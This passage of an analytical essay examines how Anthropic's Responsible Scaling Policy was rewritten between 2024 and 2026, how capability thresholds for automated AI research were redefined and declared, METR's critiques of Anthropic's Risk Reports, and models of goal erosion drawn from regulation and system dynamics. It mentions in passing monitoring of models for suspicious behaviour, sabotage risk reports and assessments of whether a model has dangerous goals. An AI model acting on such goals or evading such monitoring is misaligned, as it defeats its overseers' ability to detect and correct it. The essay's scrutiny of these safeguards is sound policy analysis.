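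Anthropic deserves some credit for choosing not to define the higher levels in a way that made compliance easy. A weak ASL-4 standard would have let the company claim that it had kept its promise, and nobody could have compared that standard with an earlier text because Anthropic still hadn't specified these levels. Such a standard would not have made the model weights any safer, but without it the public knows that the protection is missing.

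### The rewrite of February 2026

In version 3.0, Anthropic dropped the policy's central promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. A table now listed what Anthropic expected to achieve alone in one column and what the whole industry ought to do in another. Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures.

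The columns differ widely in the row on automated research, which covers AI that can replace or dramatically accelerate large teams of leading researchers. Anthropic's working test was whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year.

| Concern | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Theft and misuse from outside | Ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers; internal jailbreak testing that outperforms the company's bug bounty | A strong argument that no user or thief, even one backed by a leading state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe; this probably means security of about SL4 |
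| Insiders | Logs of all critical development work, which AI checks for suspicious behaviour by people and models | A strong argument that even malicious staff with full access, up to the chief executive, get no significant help in causing a catastrophe |
| The model's own goals | Systematic assessments of the model's behaviour, including study of its internal workings | A strong argument that the model has no dangerous goals or is otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

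The middle column lists work Anthropic will do, and the last column lists conditions that should hold when the work is finished. A company could complete all of that work and still have weights that a state can steal. Anthropic acknowledges this in the same row, where it writes that it can't on its own guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

Anthropic's own plans are much closer to its industry recommendations for less advanced systems. It expects to meet those recommendations for models that help novices make known biological or chemical weapons, and for models with opportunities to sabotage the work they do. The plans and recommendations differ more for models that could help expert teams create weapons far worse than any past pandemic. For these models, Anthropic plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, but it recommends about SL4 to the industry. A year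 earlier, it had expected a similar capability to require ASL-4 from Anthropic itself.

Anthropic justified the change by citing a collective action problem, in which no party acting alone can bring about the result they all want. The total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while the others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful company can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for.

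The rewrite changed who has to meet strong safeguards and when. Anthropic still recommends strong safeguards and did not argue that weaker ones would contain the danger, which is an unusual result on the test for drift. The difficulty of the old standard clearly influenced the change, and Anthropic said so openly. If SL4 had been cheap and quick to build, the company would have had little reason to separate its own plans from its advice to others.

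Whether this change is drift or learning depends on what the safeguards are meant to achieve. If the aim is to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable, the binding requirement moved a long way toward what was achievable, without evidence that weaker safeguards were enough. If the aim is to keep total risk low, Anthropic can reply that the old promise was never sufficient, because it could not restrain other developers. That reply also assumes that the world is safer with Anthropic at the frontier than with Anthropic paused, which the company has an obvious interest in believing. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices once they start losing recruits over them. He also grants that a company in the lead speeds up the whole field, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

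### The dispute over broken promises

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about the AI industry, objected that Anthropic had gone back on promises that other people had relied on. Nine months later, in November, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*. The organisers cited Anthropic's decision to drop unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web (2026) in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*.

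Karnofsky had expected such anger. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), posted on the day of the rewrite, he replied that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that the policy had always included a warning that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast".

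The first half of this reply is correct, since every version had a procedure for amendments and Anthropic followed it. The second half fits the policy from October 2024 onward but overstates what the first version allowed. In 2023 Anthropic could imagine a substantial loosening only in an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. Ordinary competitors with weaker safeguards did not meet that description. The broader 2024 clause applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. By Anthropic's account, nothing of the kind had happened by February 2026. The company therefore did not use the clause and replaced the policy instead.

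The objection is strong largely because a right to amend a promise doesn't settle what the company owes to people who acted on it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He doesn't name the pause commitment as an example, but a company that uses its practices to attract staff and put pressure on rivals benefits immediately, and it keeps that benefit if it later drops them.

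GovAI thought it better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make commitments it wouldn't follow. It also found the new public goals and risk reports useful for transparency, although they rely largely on the company's own account. But it worried that other developers would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their commitments without adding anything in return. In its view, whether the change does more good than harm would depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other developers react.

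The argument about honesty is strong if Anthropic would have broken the old promise when it came due. But if so, the old promise misled people for as long as it stood, and they have less reason to trust the next one. Anthropic has tried to address this in version 3.0 of the policy, which introduced the Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate document for its public goals. In the policy, Anthropic promises to "strive to avoid" making a goal less ambitious simply because it can't achieve it. This is very close to a rule against drift, though Anthropic decides for itself whether it has tried hard enough.

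### Safeguards that held or grew stronger

When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it kept the ASL-3 protections and committed to maintaining or improving them. These protections include classifiers, separate AI systems that screen conversations for help with weapons, and new classifiers must be at least as robust as the first set. The safeguards Anthropic had already built therefore became a minimum requirement, while those it had not yet built became recommendations. This is what one would expect if achievability decides which requirements stay binding, but the policy also produced a real safeguard that the company has kept.

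Some of the new goals have also brought results. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of finding jailbreaks for its biological and chemical weapons classifiers at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses. It had "moderate confidence" of succeeding by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system, compared it with bounties run from April to September, and reached the goal on October 6. It had also launched its ambitious security research projects by April and replaced that goal with more detailed ones. Version 3.2 also increased outside supervision by allowing the Long-Term Benefit Trust to request external reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers.

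*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on November 10, 2026, Anthropic announced it had met the automated research threshold, based on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress. Anthropic had adjusted the threshold's definition since 2025 but kept the idea of a doubled pace. A similar finding under version 2.2 would have required at least ASL-4 security, with protection against theft by states, while the new policy called for the projects and reports in Anthropic's plan.

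Twenty days later Amodei disclosed that the company had postponed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the main purposes were to secure the weights and improve the model's alignment. No security incident prompted the postponement. Nolan adds that Anthropic may extend the delay if progress is unsatisfactory in January. The company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

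The policy did not require this delay, but a sentence Anthropic added in April made clear that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, yet it held back a model for some of the reasons the promise had covered. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is very short compared with the years Anthropic once expected it would need to prepare protection against states. The company alone decides when the delay ends.

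Amodei's proposals for legislation repeat the division between the two columns. He wants the law to require developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own.

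## Why a costly requirement makes it harder to say that a threshold has been reached

A safeguard in an if-then commitment takes effect only when someone decides that a model has reached the capability threshold. If that decision would force a company to stop work for years, people who think the requirement is unreasonable can change it openly, as Anthropic did in February 2026, or they can conclude that the model has not reached the threshold yet. If they conclude this, the written requirement stays as strict as before, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the conclusion came from an honest reading of the evidence.

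It doesn't take any dishonesty. Suppose a company values the damage from overlooking a real crossing at 100, and the duty that follows a declaration costs it C. If p is the chance that the model has crossed the threshold, the company gains by declaring when:

100p > C

With a duty that costs 5, it pays to declare once the chance passes 5 percent. A duty that costs 60 raises the bar to 60 percent. If the duty costs 120, the company would rather keep quiet even when it is certain. Test results that point to a 30 percent chance would therefore lead to a declaration in the first case and silence in the other two. (The numbers are invented.)

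The burden of the duty can also influence the estimate of p. Staff choose which tests to run, how hard to try to draw out the capability, and how to read a borderline score. They can make most of these choices cautiously or leniently, and a reasonable person could defend either approach. These choices affect the estimate more when the evidence is weak.

### The pressure inside Anthropic

While Anthropic was preparing for ASL-4, Karnofsky worried about two thresholds, one for models that give substantial help to a state weapons programme and one for models that dramatically accelerate AI research. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching such capabilities within two years. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed either threshold would have meant a unilateral pause or slowdown, which he thought would badly damage the company and do the public little good.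 He says he felt enormous pressure to find that the models lacked the relevant capabilities and that the safeguards were on track to be strong enough.

He does not think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls as of February 2026, though he is judging as an insider. His account supports the rewrite he was defending, but few executives volunteer that their company's risk assessments were under pressure to reach a particular conclusion.

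Karnofsky expected the new policy to make it easier for a company to be honest. Under the old one, a company had to keep arguing either that its models were below the thresholds or that its safeguards met the matching standard. The periodic Risk Reports that replaced this requirement only have to describe the level of risk, however high it is. If he is right, then after February 2026 Anthropic should have become more willing to admit that it had reached a threshold.

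### The zone of ambiguity

Anthropic uses the phrase "zone of ambiguity" for cases where it cannot make a strong argument either that the risk is low or that it is high. Its main example is biology, where its models do well on quick tests but slower research has not settled what those results mean for a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do real laboratory work, and still called the results ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

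*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a trial of this kind by the research organisation Active Site, shows how a careful experiment can leave open whether a threshold has been reached. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to work with AI models from mid-2025 or with the internet alone on tasks that resemble the steps of building a virus from genetic material. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet group, which is not a meaningful difference. But the AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the internet group. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The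 models might therefore have slightly reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 without proof of danger, and more than nine months later, according to Karnofsky, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Since October 2024, the policy had encouraged this caution by requiring an affirmative case that a model was sufficiently far from a threshold, so an unclear result counted against the company.

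Low cost probably also made it easier for Anthropic to act. Anthropic reports that it could introduce the ASL-3 safeguards alone and at reasonable cost, so C in the inequality above was low and a modest chance of danger was enough to justify acting. The biology case is good evidence that Anthropic will accept a requirement it can meet at reasonable cost when the evidence of danger is unclear. It doesn't show what the company would have done if the same results had required a two-year pause.

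Anthropic had hoped to use each threshold to persuade governments and competitors to act, but the zone of ambiguity also weakened this part of its plan. If the company isn't sure that a model is dangerous, it has a weak case to put to anyone else. Karnofsky therefore thinks a unilateral pause at that point could look like crying wolf.

### How Anthropic ruled out automated research

Anthropic had the same difficulty with its threshold for a model that can do an entry-level researcher's job. On February 10, 2026, it stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgment than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make a written case about the risks from a model with misaligned goals. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports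 for its stronger models without first determining whether they had crossed the threshold, and it published the one for Opus 4.6 that day. This was another practical precaution, since writing a report is much less of a burden than pausing.

Two weeks later Anthropic published its first Risk Report, arguing that the risk of catastrophe from automated research was very low. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of the automated tests, so Anthropic based its argument mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic ran the survey.

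The most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 percent. An employee who put the chance at 40 percent would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at zero. METR suggested adding an option below 1 percent or letting people write in any figure.

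Anthropic mentioned ASL-4 in the survey's title and told employees in the opening that the survey was a main input for ruling that level in or out. A table heading referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this framing could nudge people toward understating the model's capabilities. Five of the 16 participants initially gave an answer other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. It did not follow up in the same way with employees whose first answer implied low risk. Anthropic had reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five never directly answered the question, and METR expected the report to be corrected. METR saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason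 to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone.

METR also objected to the argument itself, because AI could run all the experiments and write all the code while people still chose the research direction. That would fall short of full automation, but it could speed up progress enough to create the same dangers.

METR (2026) concluded that the Risk Report did not adequately support its finding, and that METR would probably have disagreed with that finding based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had its own test results for the model and months of public use had produced no credible reports of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of research. The record therefore supports Karnofsky on the verdict. The survey looks much like the work of an organisation that hoped for a particular answer, though ordinary haste could also explain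 its 16 respondents and clumsy wording.

### How the wording of the threshold changed

The February 2026 rewrite replaced the entry-level researcher threshold with a more distant one. A company reaches it when AI could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or when AI dramatically accelerates progress. Anthropic redefined "dramatically" twice in the next five months.

| Version | What counts as dramatic acceleration | Effect of the wording |
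|---|---|---|
| 3.0, February 2026 | AI compresses two years of progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one | Readers could take it to mean doubled progress or doubled productivity |
| 3.1, April 2026 | Models improve at twice the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the trend "could" lead to greater acceleration | Doubled productivity is not enough |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Models improve at twice that expected rate and also at twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and greater acceleration "seems likely" | AI that only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere is not enough |

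Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) uses an example to explain what doubling the rate of progress means. If a company uses 3 times as much computing power in a normal year and its methods become 3 times as efficient, its effective scale becomes 9 times as large. At twice that rate, the company makes two years of progress in one, and its effective scale becomes 81 times as large (9 × 9).

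Doubling researchers' productivity is a far lower bar than doubling the pace of progress. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates that doubling the pace of progress would require researchers' work to speed up roughly 10 times. (Cotra works at METR but wrote in a personal capacity and had no part in its assessment of Anthropic.) Progress comes from both computing power and better methods, so if computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers' work must speed up by the square of that amount, or about 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to roughly 10 because good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The estimate is rough, but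 it means that Anthropic would have reached the threshold much sooner under the productivity reading.

Anthropic called the April change a clarification that readers had asked for. That seems fair, since a phrase about compressing two years of AI progress more naturally describes progress than productivity.

The July change is more substantial. If growth in staff and computing power slowed, a company might progress at half its old pace without AI and at its old pace with it. Under the April wording, that would be twice the expected rate and could have met the threshold, but under the July wording it would not. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a reason that concerns the danger: progress might well stay steady in this situation, whereas the threshold is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI. Anthropic added that this had proven difficult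 to define in measurable terms.

This is a reasonable argument about the threshold's purpose. But Anthropic offered no new evidence with it, and replacing "could" with "seems likely" raised the threshold again. The company made both changes about a month before it published a Risk Report that concluded it was just short of the threshold. No public evidence shows that the April wording would have led to a different conclusion.

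Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons in May 2026. The earlier text covered models that significantly help expert teams make weapons far worse than COVID-19. The new text also covers weapons about as bad as COVID-19, but it applies only if the model can stand in for one of a few hundred leading specialists, which is a higher bar than significant help.

### A threshold of two

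In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic again found that it had not reached the threshold for automated research. SiliconANGLE quoted the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" after several cybersecurity incidents.

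The public version of Anthropic's Risk Report stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR, which had access to a private version, found it less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low, but the private text also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

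METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out the same day, November 5. METR's staff had studied internal measurements and interviewed Anthropic's researchers from August 12 to October 29. Most of them judged that models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Brinsa reports that they would not have been surprised if the figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

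The main published measurement was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. It gave a speed-up of 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Adding recent internal models had raised the estimate from about 1.7, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A slow period before late 2025 may also have exaggerated the later increase.

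The threshold depends on the cause of the speed-up as well as its size. METR estimated, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for roughly 80 percent of the increase in October. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. In informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence, employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers speed up. That may well be true, but it means the company is withholding evidence for commercial reasons on a question whose answer affects its own interests.

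The threshold is exactly 2 and plausible estimates range from 1.3 to 3, so whoever decides whether it has been reached has a lot of freedom. Cotra concluded from METR's findings and the July wording that Anthropic had already crossed it. A stricter reader could object that the July wording also requires twice the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that METR's baseline period may not have been the fastest.

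In a securities filing at the start of November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on November 10 it announced that it had. The policy's definition covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, so Anthropic could rely on models it had yet to build. It could have waited for an observed figure clearly above two, but it chose the more cautious reading.

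This is roughly what Karnofsky had predicted. Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic declared that it had reached the threshold that had once carried the heaviest duty. But there are other possible reasons for the declaration. Anthropic's models had improved a great deal in those months, METR had published its findings five days earlier, and a company preparing to sell shares has legal reasons to disclose important risks. The August report fits Karnofsky's prediction poorly, because Anthropic's public wording was still more reassuring than its private wording even though the duty to pause was already gone.

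### What the declaration required

Under version 3.4, Anthropic had to carry out the research projects, logging and assessments in its own plan, while the stronger safeguards, including security at about SL4, remained recommendations for the whole industry.

Declaring that a model has crossed the threshold can also make outside review mandatory. If a Risk Report covers such a model and Anthropic redacts so much that readers can't judge the report's conclusions, at least one external reviewer must see a nearly complete version and publish an assessment. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days.

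An appendix contains the nearest thing left to a duty to pause, in three commitments that depend on competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model above the threshold | Delay development and release as needed until it can strongly argue that the risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can argue strongly that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay if necessary |
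| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, at a cost Anthropic could match | Make a significant effort to catch up, without necessarily delaying |

Under these commitments, Anthropic has to act only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors, so it is not bound when the evidence is unclear. Uncertainty had the opposite effect in the biology case, where Anthropic had to increase protection unless it could show that the model was safely below the threshold. Companies rarely know much about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a commitment applies. Amodei's remark that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart suggests that the first situation is unlikely to come up often. Anthropic also says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases.

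Karnofsky gives an example of how much a requirement's difficulty can depend on how people read it. While Anthropic was preparing for ASL-3 security, employees disagreed about whether the standard required it to stop even technically skilled colleagues with authorised access from stealing model weights. Karnofsky thought that goal was unrealistic in the time available. He thought Anthropic probably met the easier reading of the standard even without its controls on how much data can leave its systems, which were among its main security projects. The footnote of May 2025 resolved the disagreement in favour of the easier reading.

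### Hazardous air pollutants before 1990

American air pollution law is a longer-running example of a trigger that imposes a severe duty. In 1970 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to list hazardous air pollutants. Once the agency listed one, it had 180 days to propose an emission standard and another 180 to issue it, unless hearings showed that the pollutant was clearly not hazardous. The standard had to give "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". Some chemicals may cause cancer at any dose, and for these only zero emissions would plainly meet that requirement. Listing a common industrial chemical could therefore threaten to close whole industries.

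Over the next 20 years the EPA listed eight pollutants and issued standards for seven. In the mid-1980s it also announced that it intended to list several more, including chromium and cadmium. Such an announcement expressed concern without triggering the 180-day deadline.

In 1990 Congress listed 189 pollutants in the law itself. It told the EPA to first set standards based on available technology and to address the remaining health risk later. The agency issued nearly 100 standards over roughly the next 15 years, many of them late.

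Congress changed who wrote the list when it changed the duty, so the jump from 8 to 189 doesn't measure how far the severe duty had held the EPA back. Regulators before 1990 also had weak evidence about low doses, small budgets, frequent lawsuits and, for much of the 1980s, a president who wanted less regulation. Strictness can't be the whole explanation, because the EPA listed few pollutants even while it was using a softer reading of the law. Its 1976 standard for vinyl chloride, used to make plastic, relied on the best available controls instead of zero emissions. In 1987 a federal court ruled that the agency must first decide what level is safe without considering cost. The best evidence that the duty mattered is the notices of intent, in which the agency named the chemicals but stopped just short of the step that would have bound it to act.

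John Mendeloff, a scholar of regulation, made a general argument of this kind about OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, in *The Dilemma of Toxic Substance Regulation: How Overregulation Causes Underregulation at OSHA* (1988). He argued that a very strict limit on one chemical costs firms so much that they fight it in hearings and in court. The agency then has to gather more evidence for each limit and completes fewer of them, while most other chemicals stay under old, loose limits. He recommended milder limits on many more substances.

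The number of rules OSHA issued is at least consistent with this. The agency adopted about 400 existing exposure limits in 1971, but completed only about a dozen major rulemakings on toxic substances before Mendeloff's book appeared. In 1989 it tried something close to his remedy, a single rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164 new ones. Although the limits were fairly mild, a federal appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because OSHA had not shown for each substance that the risk was significant and the limit feasible.

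OSHA and the EPA were making decisions about other people's factories, but an AI company that decides its own model has crossed a threshold must itself pay to meet the requirements that follow. It therefore has a stronger reason than either agency had to wait for better evidence.

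## How standards follow past performance and competitors

A drafter who weighs credit against burden, or an assessor who puts off a declaration with burdensome consequences, is responding to what a requirement will demand. Standards can also fall without any such calculation, because people tend to judge what is reasonable by what they have managed so far and what others manage. A standard that an organisation keeps missing starts to look unrealistic, and the organisation may lower it gradually without learning anything new about the danger.

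### The eroding-goals model

The standard account of this process comes from system dynamics, which uses equations to model how the parts of a system affect one another over time. An organisation that falls short of a goal can improve its performance or lower the goal. Improvement costs money and may take years, while lowering the goal closes the gap at once. Donella Meadows, in *Thinking in Systems* (2008), called the result "drift to low performance". She added that people notice bad results more than good ones, so they may lower a goal further than their actual performance warrants.

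Suppose G is the goal and P is performance, on a scale where 100 is enough to contain the danger. In each period the goal falls by a fraction a of the gap between them, and performance rises by a fraction b of the same gap:

new G = G − a(G − P)

new P = P + b(G − P)

A company sets itself a goal of 100 and achieves 40, leaving a gap of 60. If the goal falls by a tenth of the gap each period and performance rises by a fifth of it, the goal falls by 6 in the first period and performance rises by 12.

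| Period | Goal | Performance | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 1 | 94 | 52 | 42 |
| 2 | 89.8 | 60.4 | 29.4 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 66.3 | 20.6 |

The gap shrinks by 30 percent each period. Because a makes up a third of a + b, the goal gives up a third of the original 60 points, and the two lines meet at 80. In general, using the starting values of G and P, they meet at:

(bG + aP) / (a + b)

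If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, the goal gives up three quarters of the gap and they meet at 55. If a is 0, the goal stays at 100 and performance eventually reaches it. Only the ratio of a to b affects the meeting point, so a company that revises and improves twice as fast reaches the same point sooner. (All these numbers are invented.)

The company that ends at 80 has doubled its performance and meets its own standard, so its staff have some reason to be proud. But it is still 20 points below the level needed to contain the danger, and no one could learn this from its reports of progress against the goal.

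The shortfall grows if more capable models need more protection. If the sufficient level starts at 100 and rises by 5 each period, it reaches 150 after ten periods, when the company's goal is 80.6 and its performance is 78.9. Performance is then less than 2 points below the goal but about 71 points below the sufficient level. Keeping the goal fixed at 100 would help only partly, because by then 100 is also too low.

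If the company instead raises its goal by 5 points each period to keep up, but still lowers it by a tenth of the gap, the goal eventually rises by about 3.3 points per period and falls another 1.7 points behind the sufficient level each time. A requirement can therefore get stricter with every edition and still fall further below what is sufficient, so comparing a company's current safeguards with its old ones can't show whether its standards have drifted.

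### When an eroded goal recovers

The simple model does not retain the old goal. Barlas and Yasarcan (2007), in *A Comprehensive Model of Goal Dynamics in Organizations*, kept the stated goal fixed and added an unspoken one that staff pursue instead. Staff judge what they can do by a moving average of past results, which Forrester called "traditional performance", and the unspoken goal gradually moves toward that average. In one simulation the unspoken goal fell below current performance because the average still included poor early results.

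When Barlas and Yasarcan's model gave the stated goal and past results equal weight, the unspoken goal fell at first and then recovered completely. As long as the stated goal stays fixed and keeps some weight, the unspoken goal can't settle below it. They thought this result was too optimistic because the model left out deadlines. People who believe they can't reach a goal in time may give up on it, so the fuller model includes a time limit and the frustration that builds as the limit approaches.

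In February 2026, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations to the industry. It calls the recommendations the "north star" for its planning, so they could act as the fixed goal in this model and pull the company's own plans upward. That works only if Anthropic leaves them unchanged, but it expects them to "evolve significantly". Any recovery would also have to come before dangerous capabilities arrive.

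### Success as a reason to lower the standard

In the eroding-goals model, people lower a goal after failing to meet it, but a run of successes can also lower standards. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) applies the sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle Challenger to AI companies. Before the 1986 accident, engineers had repeatedly found damage to the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe.

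A shuttle's safe return was weak evidence that the next flight would be safe. If each flight had a 4 percent chance of destroying the shuttle, the program would still have had about a 38 percent chance of completing 24 flights in a row without a loss, and Challenger broke up on the 25th. Similarly, several model releases without a catastrophe are weak evidence that the safeguards would prevent a rare one.

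Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are more exposed to drift than NASA was. NASA drifted despite having mature procedures, whereas a field without a mature standard takes industry practice as its baseline. They chose cases that had ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. Jens Rasmussen, a pioneer of system safety, thought organisations could manage drift. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) summarises his view that safety defences tend to degrade when cost pressure dominates, but predictably enough that someone given the responsibility can watch for it.

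### Competitors as a second reference point

In *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), Richard Cyert and James March described a firm's new goal as a weighted average of its previous goal, its own recent results and the results of comparable firms. Later researchers found support for all three parts. Theresa Lant (1992) found that teams running simulated companies adjusted their goals toward their results, with a lasting bias toward optimism. Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002) found that comparison with others also influenced goals inside an American financial services company. Both studies looked at business targets, where missing the goal means lower sales, so people may hold on to a safety standard more firmly.

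Adding competitors to the simple model introduces a third fraction, c, by which the goal moves toward their level each period. Suppose a rival stays at 50 and both a and c are 0.1. The company's new goal is 0.8 times its old goal of 100, plus 0.1 times its own performance of 40, plus 0.1 times the rival's 50, or 89. Without the rival, it would be 94.

The long-run effect is much larger. The company's goal stopped falling at 80 when it followed only the company's own performance, but with a rival fixed at 50, it keeps falling until it reaches 50, because any higher goal still leaves a gap. A smaller c slows the fall but doesn't change where it ends. If b stays at 0.2, the company's performance climbs to about 68 and then sinks back toward 50. A promise to keep existing safeguards, like the one Anthropic made for ASL-3, would stop this decline in performance.

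With the same fraction, a rival fixed at 90 would raise the company's goal to 90, 10 points higher than it would have reached alone. If two companies adjust equally toward each other's goals, they meet halfway. If one never moves and all the others follow it, they all end at its level, whether high or low.

### How the frameworks count competitors

In its first policy, Anthropic effectively set c to zero. It measured a model's danger against search engines and textbooks, not against other companies' models. Later texts brought competitors in:

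| Text | When competitors count | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes a threshold, or soon will, without equivalent safeguards and seriously endangers the world | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | OpenAI rigorously confirms that a rival has developed or released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Don't meaningfully increase overall risk; announce the change; stay more protective than the rival and share evidence of this |
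| Anthropic, July 2026 | Risk across the industry is high, and Anthropic partly justifies going ahead by the risk that others unavoidably pose | Explain the comparison, the benefits and its own advocacy in a Risk Report |

Anthropic put the 2024 escape clause in a footnote about how it changes its policy. It reasoned that its own contribution to the risk would be small in such a situation, so it "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". The clause was much broader than the exception it replaced, but the changelog for that edition describes eleven notable changes and omits this one.

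In 2024 Anthropic still compared a model's help with weapons to what people could find online in 2023, and OpenAI compares it to the tools available in 2021. Because these baselines are fixed, a competitor's release can't raise the thresholds, but it can affect how much protection a model gets after crossing one.

OpenAI can also take competitors into account less visibly. When its Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", including how well other companies protect similar models. A rival's weak safeguards could therefore influence this judgment without any formal adjustment to OpenAI's requirements. The conditions on the escape clause, including the duty to announce a change, apply only to formal adjustments.

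In its marginal-risk analysis of 2026, Anthropic argues that its own systems add relatively little to the danger other systems already pose. If this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the Risk Report, which the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer can normally approve themselves. Under the 2024 policy, the company only had to consult the Trust before lowering a safeguard. Anthropic also promises to admit when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if it adds little to the total. Outsiders would then have a better chance of noticing that competitors had influenced the decision. Anthropic has also promised to maintain its ASL-3 protections as a minimum, but the policy does not commit it to a higher fixed level of security for more dangerous models.

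### The case for these clauses and the objection to them

Anthropic's collective-action argument is strongest when an attacker needs only one unprotected model. If a terrorist can get the same help from a rival's model, Anthropic may lose customers and research time to strict safeguards that prevent few attacks. A company that can never take rivals' safeguards into account might spend heavily for almost no public benefit.

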